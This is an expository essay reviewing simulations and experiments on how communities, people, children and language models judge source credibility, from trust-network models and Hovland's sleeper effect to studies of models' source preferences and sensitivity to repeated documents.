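If m is 2, an agent ignores anyone whose degree of belief differs from its own by 0.5 or more. Once the supporters of the new option are almost certain, they can't persuade anyone whose belief is below 0.5. These doubters don't try the new option themselves, so they never get evidence that would change their minds. O'Connor and Weatherall found that communities could split permanently in this way. The two groups stay apart because the doubters ignore the supporters' reports, whereas John and Mary each became more certain from the same reports, which one accepted and the other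 reversed. If m is 1 or less, every report keeps some weight, and the doubters can still change their minds.

### Everyone follows the best track record

Judging people by their past accuracy should avoid this problem, but it can create another. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per step, and some interpret the results better than others. They can all see how accurate everyone's past predictions were, and each combines their own view with those of the people who have done best. The group ends up less accurate than one in which everyone works alone, and it becomes worse at recognizing its most accurate members.

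A whole community can end up following someone who was merely lucky early on. If 30 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them gets all five right. Once everyone follows such a person, their beliefs become so similar that their later track records barely differ. An agent that uses multiplicative weights is guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best source, but that guarantee is less useful if the sources are also following one another and have all become worse.

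Huang found that accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random, because this kept opinions varied but also gave weight to poor judges. Random selection is also hard to organize, since each scientist would rather consult the people with the best records and leave the random choices to others.

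Pozzi's *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge* reports a more favourable result. Agents face 100 problems in turn, with 100 rounds for each. In each round they can investigate, ask another agent or keep their current belief, and they become more likely to repeat choices that have worked. When agents also came to rely on others who had given them wrong answers, groups of five were right 64% of the time and groups of 100 only 24%. The best investigators spent too much time listening to others. When agents came to rely only on those who had been right, groups of 100 were right 85% of the time, because the better investigators mostly investigated and the others learned from them.

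This worked less well when members kept leaving. With a 5% chance of replacement each round, an agent stays for about 20 rounds on average, which leaves little time to learn whom to trust. In large groups whose members began by distrusting everyone, accuracy was 74% when they learned to trust every accurate source and 79% when they learned to trust them only half as readily. That difference is too small to be sure of, but Pozzi also found that the most reliable members did worse when they trusted others more, because they investigated less. So a policy that helps the average member may reduce the accuracy of the members everyone else relies on.

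In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested whether a community can discover its experts without anyone keeping scores. They used the probabilities that 376 Americans had given to 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Each person became an agent whose urn started with one ball for every member, including itself. In each round, the agent drew a ball, compared that member's answer on one claim with its own, and added a ball for whichever of the two had been closer to the truth.

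After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often the others consulted an agent and how many claims it classified correctly was about 0.81. Pooling everyone's balls, as a community does when it shares reputations, identified the good judges faster. Sharing reputations did no harm here because the agents' answers never changed, so an agent who became popular by luck couldn't make anyone else's answers worse. The agents also learned the truth after every comparison. In Huang's model, by contrast, people revise their beliefs to match those of the leaders, so early mistakes spread.

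### Copying in a changing world

A community can also suffer when too many of its members copy, even if everyone is honest. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of people who either learn for themselves, which takes effort, or copy others, which is easier but risks picking up outdated habits. According to *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Rogers found that the option to copy left the population no better off.

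To see why, suppose that knowing how to find food is worth 1. People can always work it out for themselves at a cost of 0.2, which leaves them with 0.8. Copying costs nothing, but a copier adopts the habit of a random member of the previous generation, and there is a 10% chance that the world has changed since then and old habits no longer work. If p is the share of copiers, the chance s that a copier is right is

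s = 0.9 × (1 − p + ps)

The first copier does well, with an expected payoff of 0.9, because everyone else has learned for themselves. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose habits may be several generations out of date. When 56% of people copy, copying and learning alone both have an expected payoff of 0.8, so nobody gains by switching. The average payoff is then the same as if copying were impossible. If everyone copied, they would all become permanently wrong after the first change in the environment.

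If the chance of a change were only 1% per generation, 96% of people would copy, but the average would still be 0.8. If it were 20% or more, copying would have no advantage. In the original example, the group would do best, averaging 0.82, if only about a third of its members copied. But copiers would then average 0.86, so more people would start copying until the advantage disappeared. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* calls this free-riding, in which people explore too little because they hope to learn from others' efforts.

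People can solve this problem by copying first and learning for themselves only if the copied habit fails. Everyone then ends up with a habit that works, nine in ten of them by copying alone, and the average rises to 0.98. This assumes that people can tell with little effort when a habit has failed, which is easier with food than with a medical treatment. In simulations for *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), matching each learner with a suitable person or AI system to learn from also made the population better off than copying without such guidance.

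### The social learning tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) offered a prize of €10,000 for the best strategy for combining copying with independent learning. The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours, with different payoffs that changed at random. An agent spent each round trying a new behaviour, observing what another agent was doing, or using a behaviour it already knew and collecting the payoff. Agents sometimes misread what they observed. More successful agents had more offspring, who usually inherited their strategy.

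Among the 104 entries, those that did more of their learning by observing tended to do better, and the winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. Theory at the time had mostly predicted that a mixture of observing and trying new behaviours would win. Observation worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs average 1 and everyone performs the best of five behaviours, an observed behaviour is worth about 2.3 on average, compared with 1 for a behaviour tried at random.

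A follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, reports that the best strategies relied almost entirely on copying even when the environment changed rapidly. Rapid change makes an agent's own discoveries outdated as well as copied information, and agents soon drop behaviours that stop working, so an observer mostly sees behaviours that still work. The winning strategy also gave less weight to older information. The most successful strategies did most of their learning just after payoffs fell, and otherwise used what they knew.

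The tournament doesn't refute Rogers. Rendell and colleagues scored each strategy by how common it became, which doesn't show how well off the population was. Discountmachine also competed against strategies that tried new behaviours. In a community of pure copiers, a new behaviour could appear only through a copying error. Agents also couldn't recognize one another, so the tournament tested how much to copy but not whom to trust.

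### Why the models disagree

These models give conflicting advice partly because their agents exchange different things. The townspeople exchange data, Mayo-Wilson's scientists exchange answers, and Huang's agents average their degrees of belief. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* compares all three in the same simulation. Ten agents collected one piece of evidence each round for 100 rounds. They either shared the evidence, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', told one another "yes" or "no", or worked alone.

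When the agents interpreted evidence correctly, sharing it worked best and averaging came second. When some overrated the evidence and others underrated it, averaging worked best because their errors partly cancelled. If the evidence was also weak, sharing it was worse than working alone, because more evidence made the agents who misread it more certain of the wrong answer. Exchanging yes-or-no answers did worst, and sometimes led the whole group to a false belief that its members would have avoided by working alone.

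Assaad concludes that yes-or-no testimony is too crude for science. But the agents also used it badly, because they counted a neighbour's answer as new evidence every time the neighbour repeated it. If each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eight neighbours who all say "no" shift the odds by a factor of about 26 in a single round, while the agent's own evidence shifts them by a factor of only 1.5. Agents that allowed for repetition might do much better with the same answers.

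Assaad thinks such models show how something could happen, but not that it does. For example, they can show that honest, careful people could become permanently divided, but not how often real scientific communities do. A recommendation is more convincing if it holds under several kinds of communication, or if independent evidence shows that a community communicates as the model assumes.

Real communities also contain people with different policies, and many of them copy very little. In a quiz experiment in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, only 19 of 225 participants copied on more than half of the 100 questions. Yet participants who could see how well others had done scored higher when they copied more. In 16 of the 20 groups with that information, members copied one person more than ten times. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several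 research groups have found that people copy less than would be best for them. In Rogers' model, this reluctance could benefit everyone else, because individuals still gain by copying well past the point that is best for the group.

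## How people judge credibility

Programmers chose the policies in most of these simulations, but people have their own. Psychologists have studied people's policies since the 1940s, usually by varying who makes a claim or how often a source is right, and measuring how far people accept the claim.

### Who is speaking

The simplest cue is the source's name. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Different students read the same article under different names. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% had.

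The main results come from 61 students who answered questions before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. They learned about as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, but the trusted sources changed more minds. Trusted sources moved students towards an article's conclusion in a net 23% of cases (the share who moved towards it minus the share who moved away), compared with under 7% for distrusted sources. The named source also affected how students judged the argument. Students who trusted the source and already agreed with the article thought the facts justified its conclusion 72% of the time, compared with 37% for students who neither trusted the source nor already agreed.

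The results varied by topic. Oppenheimer produced a net shift of 36% and Pravda none, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. That could be chance, since each group had only about 30 students, or students may have thought a gossip columnist knew something about films.

Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of experiments on source credibility in 2004 and found that credible sources are usually more persuasive, with some exceptions. For example, a less credible speaker can do better with an audience that already agrees, perhaps because listeners who doubt the speaker think of their own arguments.

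### When people stop thinking of the source

Four weeks later, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. The net shift had fallen from 23% to about 12% for trusted sources and risen from 7% to 14% for distrusted ones. Researchers had already seen a similar pattern with an American army film and called it the sleeper effect. They suggested that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said.

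More than half of Hovland and Weiss's students could still name the distrusted sources when asked, so they hadn't simply forgotten them. Hovland and Weiss thought the students no longer had the source in mind when they considered the issue. If so, reminding people of the source should restore the difference in influence between trusted and distrusted sources, and Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that it did.

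It is less certain that a distrusted source gains influence over time, since the gap would also close if only the trusted source lost influence. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974), Gillig and Greenwald ran a sleeper-effect experiment seven times, with 656 people in total. The distrusted source never gained influence, but the trusted source lost some when people weren't prepared to argue against the message. Kumkale and Albarracín later combined the available studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that distrusted sources do gain influence under certain conditions. Both the arguments and the reason for doubt must make a strong first impression. The gain is larger when people are able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learn the reason for doubt only after the message, as in Hovland and Weiss's study, which named the source at the end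 of each article.

An agent that has weighed a report correctly can forget its source and keep the resulting belief, at least until it learns something new about the source. People who show the sleeper effect instead remember the arguments but stop discounting them for their source. Someone who reads an alarming article about a food additive, then learns that a competitor paid for it, may sensibly doubt the article that evening but worry about the additive a month later.

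### Learning from experience

People can't judge an unfamiliar source by its reputation. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can learn a source's reliability from its record. Participants imagined living on a planet where, in each round, either a blue or a green policy was better. A news station showed them five experts, each endorsing one of the policies, and they stated how confident they were in blue or green. Each participant spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. The researchers told them only that stations might be more or less informative, or biased.

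The table shows how the stations worked and what a person who knew this should believe when three experts endorse blue and two endorse green.

| Station | Expert endorses blue when blue is better | Expert endorses blue when green is better | Correct belief in blue after a 3–2 vote for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 25% | 75% | 25% |
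| Biased | 90% | 50% | 19% |

The biased station's experts have the same error rates as the shop assistant who leaned towards blue vacuum cleaners. They favour blue so strongly that a narrow majority for blue is evidence for green.

In the first experiment, 123 Americans found out after each round which policy had been better. By the end, they had learned to reverse the reversed station's advice, and their answers were almost as accurate with that station as with the helpful one. They had also learned to give the random station little weight, though still slightly too much. They had more trouble with the biased station. After a 3–2 vote for blue, people were on average almost undecided, when they should have been fairly confident in green. Even this partial adjustment for the bias came from a minority, and most people responded much as they would to an unbiased station.

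Someone who understands the biased station, and chooses blue only when at least four experts endorse it, will be right 87% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always follows the majority. The person who follows the majority may not notice the mistake, because a station that is right three times out of four seems quite good.

In the second experiment, 111 other people were never told the right answer. Instead, they saw a second panel of five experts and knew that each was right 75% of the time. A majority of such a panel is right in about 90% of rounds, so an ideal learner would have done almost as well as before, but the participants did noticeably worse. With the reversed station, they were wrong more often than right in the first half of the rounds and only got back to chance in the second. They continued to give the random station substantial weight, and on average they showed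 no sign of detecting the bias.

Schulz and colleagues also estimated how reliable people assumed a station was before seeing any of its reports. The average was 0.60 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second, where 0.5 would mean expecting random reports. The researchers describe this trust as suboptimal in their task but probably useful in daily life, where most information is true. Even in the task, 0.60 was a reasonable starting point, since an expert was right 55% of the time on average across the four stations. But the stations differed greatly in reliability, and people who learned slowly kept treating the bad ones as average.

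In the first experiment, participants learned that a station was helpful about as quickly as they learned that one was unhelpful, so there was no sign that trust is hard to win and easy to lose, as people often say. Participants also distinguished trust from usefulness. They trusted the reversed station least, yet some said it had improved their decisions.

### Sources that change

None of these stations changed during its 28 rounds. In a 2007 experiment, Timothy Behrens and colleagues studied what people do when the world changes. Participants repeatedly chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay. The better option stayed the same in one part of the experiment and switched every 30 or 40 trials in another. People gave recent results more weight when it was switching.

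How much an agent should discount old reports depends on how often things change. In a 2008 experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people chose between options with advice from someone who sometimes had a reason to mislead them. The adviser's honesty was steady at some times and changeable at others, and people adjusted how fast they learned about the adviser separately from how fast they learned about the options. These participants got plenty of feedback, whereas a reader whose newspaper has become less accurate may wait years for one clear correction.

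### Knowing that a source is worthless

Even people who know how reliable a source is don't always use that knowledge correctly. In the main experiment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They couldn't see whether they had won and had to rely on reports from three computerized agents, one per choice. The researchers explained that one agent always told the truth, another did so 75% of the time and the third 50% of the time, and quizzed participants to check that they understood.

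People learned more from the more truthful agents, as they should. The third agent's reports were random, so people should have ignored them. But people were still about five percentage points more likely to choose a machine again after this agent reported a win than after it reported a loss.

This finding is less secure than it looks, because an earlier experiment in the same study, with 104 people, found no such effect. The researchers suspect that the main experiment was more demanding, because people had to keep track of three pairs of machines at once instead of one. The researchers also told participants that the agent lied half the time, but not that this made its reports worthless. People could easily have thought the reports were still worth half as much.

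In both experiments, the agent that always told the truth had more influence than the researchers' Bayesian models predicted. It had the most influence when the previous report on the same pair of machines had come from a less truthful agent. The researchers call this a contrast effect and suggest it may lead people to jump to conclusions. For example, someone who has been reading rumours about a vaccine might make too much of the first solid report of a side effect.

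The researchers also proposed that people use doubtful sources to believe what they like, accepting reports of a win and dismissing reports of a loss as lies. People did learn more from reported wins than from reported losses. If the proposal is right, this difference should be greater for less truthful agents, but in the main experiment it was about the same size for all three. It was greater for the less truthful agents only as a proportion of how much people learned from them overall, which was little.

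One of the reviewers of *Disinformation elicits learning biases* objected that dividing a constant difference by a smaller total always makes it look larger. The same reviewer pointed out that people who tend to repeat their choices can seem to be learning more from wins. In the researchers' simulations, that tendency produced a weaker version of the same general pattern. The reviewer suggested giving people some reports about machines they hadn't chosen, which would separate the two explanations. Another reviewer thought the Bayesian models were too simple to rule out Bayesian reasoning. So the experiments give good evidence that people use information about credibility, but only weak evidence that doubtful sources make wishful thinking worse.

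### Judging by plausibility

People also judge a source by what it says, as Anna did with her acquaintance. Collins and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine hearing advice about coughs from Michael, who was either a specialist nurse or a drug addict. He recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium. The experiment had two versions, each with several such scenarios. In both, a plausible claim raised the source's rating by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. An implausible claim lowered it by 1.1 points in the first version but by only 0.2 in the second, too little to show whether there was any effect.

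In another experiment, 416 people rated a claim they had no reason to believe or doubt, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Some had first read another claim from the same speaker. They rated the second claim about 0.6 points higher when the first was plausible than when it was implausible, although nobody had asked them about the speaker's reliability. People seem to revise their trust in a speaker without prompting and use it to judge the speaker's next claim.

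People believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable speaker, by 0.7 points in one test and 1.7 in the other. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than chance. Michael, one of the speakers, has an addiction, but it is hard to see why that would make him anti-reliable about drinking fluids. He might have a motive to recommend valium, but people could also be reasoning that if a claim had good support, someone more credible would be making it. They would then be judging the evidence they hadn't heard, which could be reasonable in an experiment where someone has chosen the speaker for them.

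How well judging sources by plausibility works depends on how accurate one's beliefs already are. People can use this method far more often than they can use a track record, because implausible claims are much more common than claims someone has proved wrong. For the same reason, people with many false beliefs will lower their trust in many good sources.

### Advice and one's own opinion

When people already have an answer of their own, they usually give it more weight than anyone else's. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the person moves:

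weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130, for example, has given the advice a weight of 30%. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described this as egocentric discounting in 2000 and attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of around 40%.

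If a person and their adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is 50%. A slightly lower weight does very little harm. If each estimate has a mean squared error of 1, an even split reduces it to 0.50 and a weight of 40% reduces it to 0.52. A weight of 40% would be ideal if the adviser's mean squared error were one and a half times the person's own, and a cautious person might assume something like that about a stranger.

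However, the average weight can be misleading. If people ignored advice half the time and moved 80% of the way towards it the other half, the average weight would still be 40%, but the mean squared error would be 0.84. Soll and Larrick's participants were closer to this pattern, choosing one of the two estimates nearly half the time. People may lose more accuracy by so often choosing one estimate instead of combining them than by undervaluing advice.

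### What children keep track of

Experiments show that small children start to discriminate between reliable and unreliable speakers quite early, although Reid based his argument on how readily they believe adults. In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. When the speakers later disagreed about the name of an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed the difference preferred the speaker who had been right.

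In 2007, Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues varied how often speakers made mistakes. Four-year-olds preferred a speaker who was right 75% of the time to one who was right 25% of the time. Three-year-olds showed a preference only when one of the speakers had made no mistakes. They seemed to notice whether a speaker had ever been wrong but not how often, which is a poor way to choose between sources that all make some mistakes.

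Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber found in 2009 that three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand that what a liar says is false until about age four, and over the next two years they became better at taking into account whether a speaker intended to deceive.

Three-year-olds can choose which of two speakers to believe, but they find it hard to disbelieve someone who is the only speaker. In experiments by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues in 2010, an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was under the wrong cup. Many of the children believed the adult in all eight rounds, though they did better when an arrow pointed to the wrong cup and nobody spoke. So Reid was partly right. Their trust probably does them little harm as long as the adults around them rarely lie.

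### Are people gullible?

People disagree about how gullible adults are. Sperber and colleagues give an evolutionary reason to think they aren't very gullible. As in the evolutionary argument against believing everyone, listening benefits people only if they can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Since people communicate all the time, they must be good enough at this for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average.

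In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had instead concluded that people automatically accept what they hear, and reject it afterwards if they have the time and attention. In their experiments, they showed participants made-up statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants whom the researchers distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true.

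Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. They cite a later, otherwise similar experiment in which people did not automatically accept statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". They also ask how people who believe by default could notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already paying some attention. This is a fair question for Levine's theory, which relies on triggers, though people might need very little vigilance to notice an obvious trigger.

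The evolutionary argument does not rule out ruinous mistakes, because listening can be worthwhile on average even if people sometimes make them. The argument also concerns the conditions in which human communication evolved, when people mostly heard from others they knew and would meet again. It is weak evidence of how people will cope with an anonymous website.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, reviewed more direct evidence in "How Gullible Are We?" (2017). He argues that mass persuasion mostly fails, and works mainly when the message matches what people already think. For example, studies of Nazi radio propaganda found that it made people more anti-Semitic in places with a history of anti-Semitism, but not elsewhere. On this view, people are too reluctant to accept true information that conflicts with their beliefs.

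This is good evidence that people don't believe just anything. It doesn't show that they can tell truth from falsehood, because people who accept whatever fits their existing beliefs will also accept lies that fit them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* raises a related worry about Mercier's later book on the subject. The reviewer agrees that an advertisement can tip people towards one of two nearly identical products without their being gullible, but thinks that such responsiveness still gives manipulators an opportunity.

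Mercier's side has a harder time explaining experiments in which people believe things they know enough to reject. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a cupboard contained paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating a false statement makes it seem truer, even to people who know better. Someone who knows that Scotsmen wear kilts will find it slightly easier to believe that the skirt is called a sari if they have already read that claim.

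Both results suggest a weakness in how people handle information, since neither involves a clever deceiver. But the effect of repetition is small compared with the effect of knowledge, and it concerns trivia that people have little reason to check. They may still be vigilant about more important matters, such as whom to lend money to.

### Belief and doubt in the news

"Gullible" can mean unable to tell true claims from false ones, or inclined to believe claims when unsure. News experiments let researchers measure the two separately. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false.

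People distinguished true news from false news fairly well. On average, they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher, which is a large difference, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in this direction. Among participants with individual ratings available, 80% rated true news higher overall. This is much better than people's near-chance performance at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. False news contains recognizable clues, such as sensationalism or political slant, more often than a liar's manner does.

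People also leaned towards doubt. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), they rated true news about 0.60 on average and false news about 0.36, so they underrated true news by about 0.40 and overrated false news by about 0.36. In the full analysis this bias was 0.32 standard deviations, and 59% of individuals had it, while 35% leaned towards belief. Politics affected the bias but had no clear effect on the ability to tell true from false. People doubted news that didn't suit their side, whether it was true or false, and were roughly neutral towards news that did.

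The bias towards doubt depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. It was about half a standard deviation in studies with a four-point scale and almost zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was more than twice as large for headlines shown with a picture and an introductory sentence (as on social media) as for headlines shown alone.

The choice of headlines matters even more. Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random, and many they pick are blatantly false. For three papers, researchers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, instead of relying on fact-checkers, and had people rate them shortly afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards belief. Pfänder and Altay therefore say the bias towards doubt probably depends on which false news researchers use.

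Even a real bias towards doubt in these experiments might not carry over to daily life. A participant asked to rate twenty headlines for accuracy can guess that many will be false, so doubt is sensible. If the same person doubted as much while reading ordinary news, of which perhaps 95% is reliable, they would reject far more truth than falsehood. But people reading the news aren't usually thinking about accuracy, so they may be less doubtful and also less discerning.

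### Outside the laboratory

In experiments, researchers usually choose which sources people see. Hovland and Weiss warned that their results applied to a "captive audience", and the same is true of nearly every study since. In daily life, people can put down a newspaper they don't trust. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves from misinformation mainly by avoiding unreliable outlets, not by spotting false stories one at a time. They cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings of them. If Pfänder and Altay are right, a test that hides the outlet, or uses an invented one, removes much of the information people rely on.

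This also qualifies the finding that people miss bias. Participants in the news-station experiment had to work out the slant from 28 votes by a meaningless symbol, whereas newspaper readers have often heard which party a paper supports. Schulz and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people corrected for slanted news and so judged more accurately, and a laboratory study in which people made mistakes when seeking information from biased sources. Bias probably misleads people most when an outlet is new or hides its leanings, and least when its slant is well known.

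People who learn well in the laboratory may not choose their sources well outside it. Schulz and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted other people and the media, and what news they followed, but found no link between the answers and performance in the task. With samples of 123 and 111, they could easily have missed a modest link. People may also choose their news for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting their own side to be right.

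Readers who can leave a source tend to correct mistaken trust more easily than mistaken distrust, because they stop seeing evidence about a source once they leave it. Suppose a reader gives up on any website whose first two stories turn out to be wrong. A site that is right 75% of the time will fail this test one time in sixteen, and the reader will never find out that it was a good one. A reader who stays too long with a bad site will keep getting evidence against it, as long as the truth comes out.

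In experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, the people who thought most highly of others were also the best at working out whom to trust. Harkness (2020), who describes the result in a review of Mercier's book, takes it to mean that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt. On this view, cynics get less practice, like the learning agents that never asked their adviser a question and so never discovered that it was excellent. It could also work the other way round, since people who are good at spotting cheats run less risk by thinking well of everyone else.

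## Which cues language models use to weigh a source

A language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further on examples of better and worse answers. If most writers treat one newspaper's reports as fact and make fun of another's, the model has to learn the difference to predict their writing well, and it can do so without being told whom to believe. Many systems also put documents such as search results into the model's prompt. The answer then depends on how much weight the model gives each document relative to the others and to what it learned in training, so the model has a trust policy even if its developers never chose one.

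Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, deliberately trained a preference for some sources over others into three small models. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto-Varnis and Temnuki-Dalnuki, and used 5,000 examples to train the models to pick the product that better met a customer's request. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally suitable products. When its name was on the better product in 20% of the examples, they chose it about a quarter of the time. They had no preference when its name was on the better product in half of the examples.

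A preference like this does no harm when two products are equally good, but it becomes harmful when it outweighs a visible difference between them. In tests with real search results, Song and colleagues looked at cases where the less suitable of two items came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site. When a model chose only one of the two, it typically picked the less suitable item about two-thirds of the time.

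Some of this preference seems to come from the models filling in missing facts. Five models chose between products from a favoured and a disfavoured retailer. Adding the same price to both descriptions made them choose the favoured retailer 3 to 28 percentage points less often. A reasonable prior should weaken like this when facts are supplied, but the models still chose that retailer 59% to 94% of the time.

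It is harder to say which ordinary text creates these preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) counted how often news outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. This isn't surprising, since people also mention journalistic standards when criticizing an outlet for lacking them.

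### When documents contradict each other

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which kinds of source models favour when neither answer is more plausible. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organizations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They asked thirteen models to choose between the two answers, first without sources and then with invented ones, and measured how far the sources changed the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

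All the models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Khan and colleagues found that follower counts had a less consistent effect, with some models preferring sources with fewer followers.

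A model can rank sources consistently even when the source has little effect on its answers. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, attributing one answer to a government agency and the other to a social media user changed the probabilities by only about three percentage points. A model's stated view of which source is more credible is also a poor guide to its behaviour. In 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues found that the model's stated preference was usually stronger than the preference it showed in its behaviour, and in 38 cases the two favoured different sources.

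Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The researchers set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

- Two users each had their own copy of the same table. The answer moved towards the users by 34 points on average, and every model now preferred their answer.
- One user's table appeared twice. The answer moved by 30 points, and again every model preferred the user's answer.
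- Two users' names appeared above a single table. The answer moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency's.

The models therefore responded far more to a second copy than to a second person, though only the person could have added evidence. Yousif and colleagues found that people sometimes count copies as additional evidence too.

Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and told it to consider credibility. In a test with a government agency and an unnamed source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept about 72% of the original preference for the agency. The researchers point out that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in this experiment. Deleting them is much harder when the copies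 are reworded.

Documents can also contradict what a model knows. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. A model sometimes has to trust a document over its own memory, which may be outdated, but these questions were about facts that don't change.

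The model was harder to mislead about a fact when it could also answer related questions. For a fact about one of a mathematician's jobs, related questions might cover the rest of his career. In a test with a single misleading message, accuracy fell by 18 points on questions where the model answered related questions well and by 29 points where it answered them poorly.

### The name at the top of the page

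Real news outlets differ in reputation as well as type. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which can read screenshots of web pages. They put the names of eight outlets above the same six articles and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave "yes" log-odds of 6.32 (a probability of 99.8%) for the *New York Times* and −4.59 (about 1%) for the *National Enquirer*. Logos without names produced a similar ranking.

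This ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. That suggests the name is generally a good cue, although eight outlets are too few to be sure how good. The model still made individual mistakes, such as classifying the *Daily Mail* as probably credible when the website gives it a low rating.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational language. The dubious version with trusted outlets scored higher than the careful version with distrusted ones, at 83% versus 27% (average log-odds converted to probabilities). By their measure, the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the content.

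The researchers describe this as deference to the source, since the model could tell which articles cited specific sources when asked. But their main question was about the news source, not the article, and one sloppy story in the *New York Times* shouldn't make a reader distrust the whole newspaper. The 1.8 also depends on the researchers' choices, and would probably have been smaller if the outlets had been more similar or the articles had differed more. The outlet mattered more than the content for five of seven models, and the author's name mattered much less than the content for all seven.

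There is good evidence that a specific internal signal produces these ratings. A model processes a page in a series of steps called layers. Liao and Cao recorded the model's internal activity on a *Daily Mail* page and copied it, one layer at a time, into the model while it processed the same article from the *National Enquirer*. Copying from the early layers did almost nothing, but copying from layer 19 of 28 onwards moved the *Enquirer*'s rating towards the *Daily Mail*'s. They also found a pattern of activity that tracked credibility, and weakened it when the model read pages from trusted outlets. When the articles were dubious, this cut the trusted outlets' advantage by 41%. Adjusting the pattern changed the ratings of seven outlets that they hadn't used to find it.

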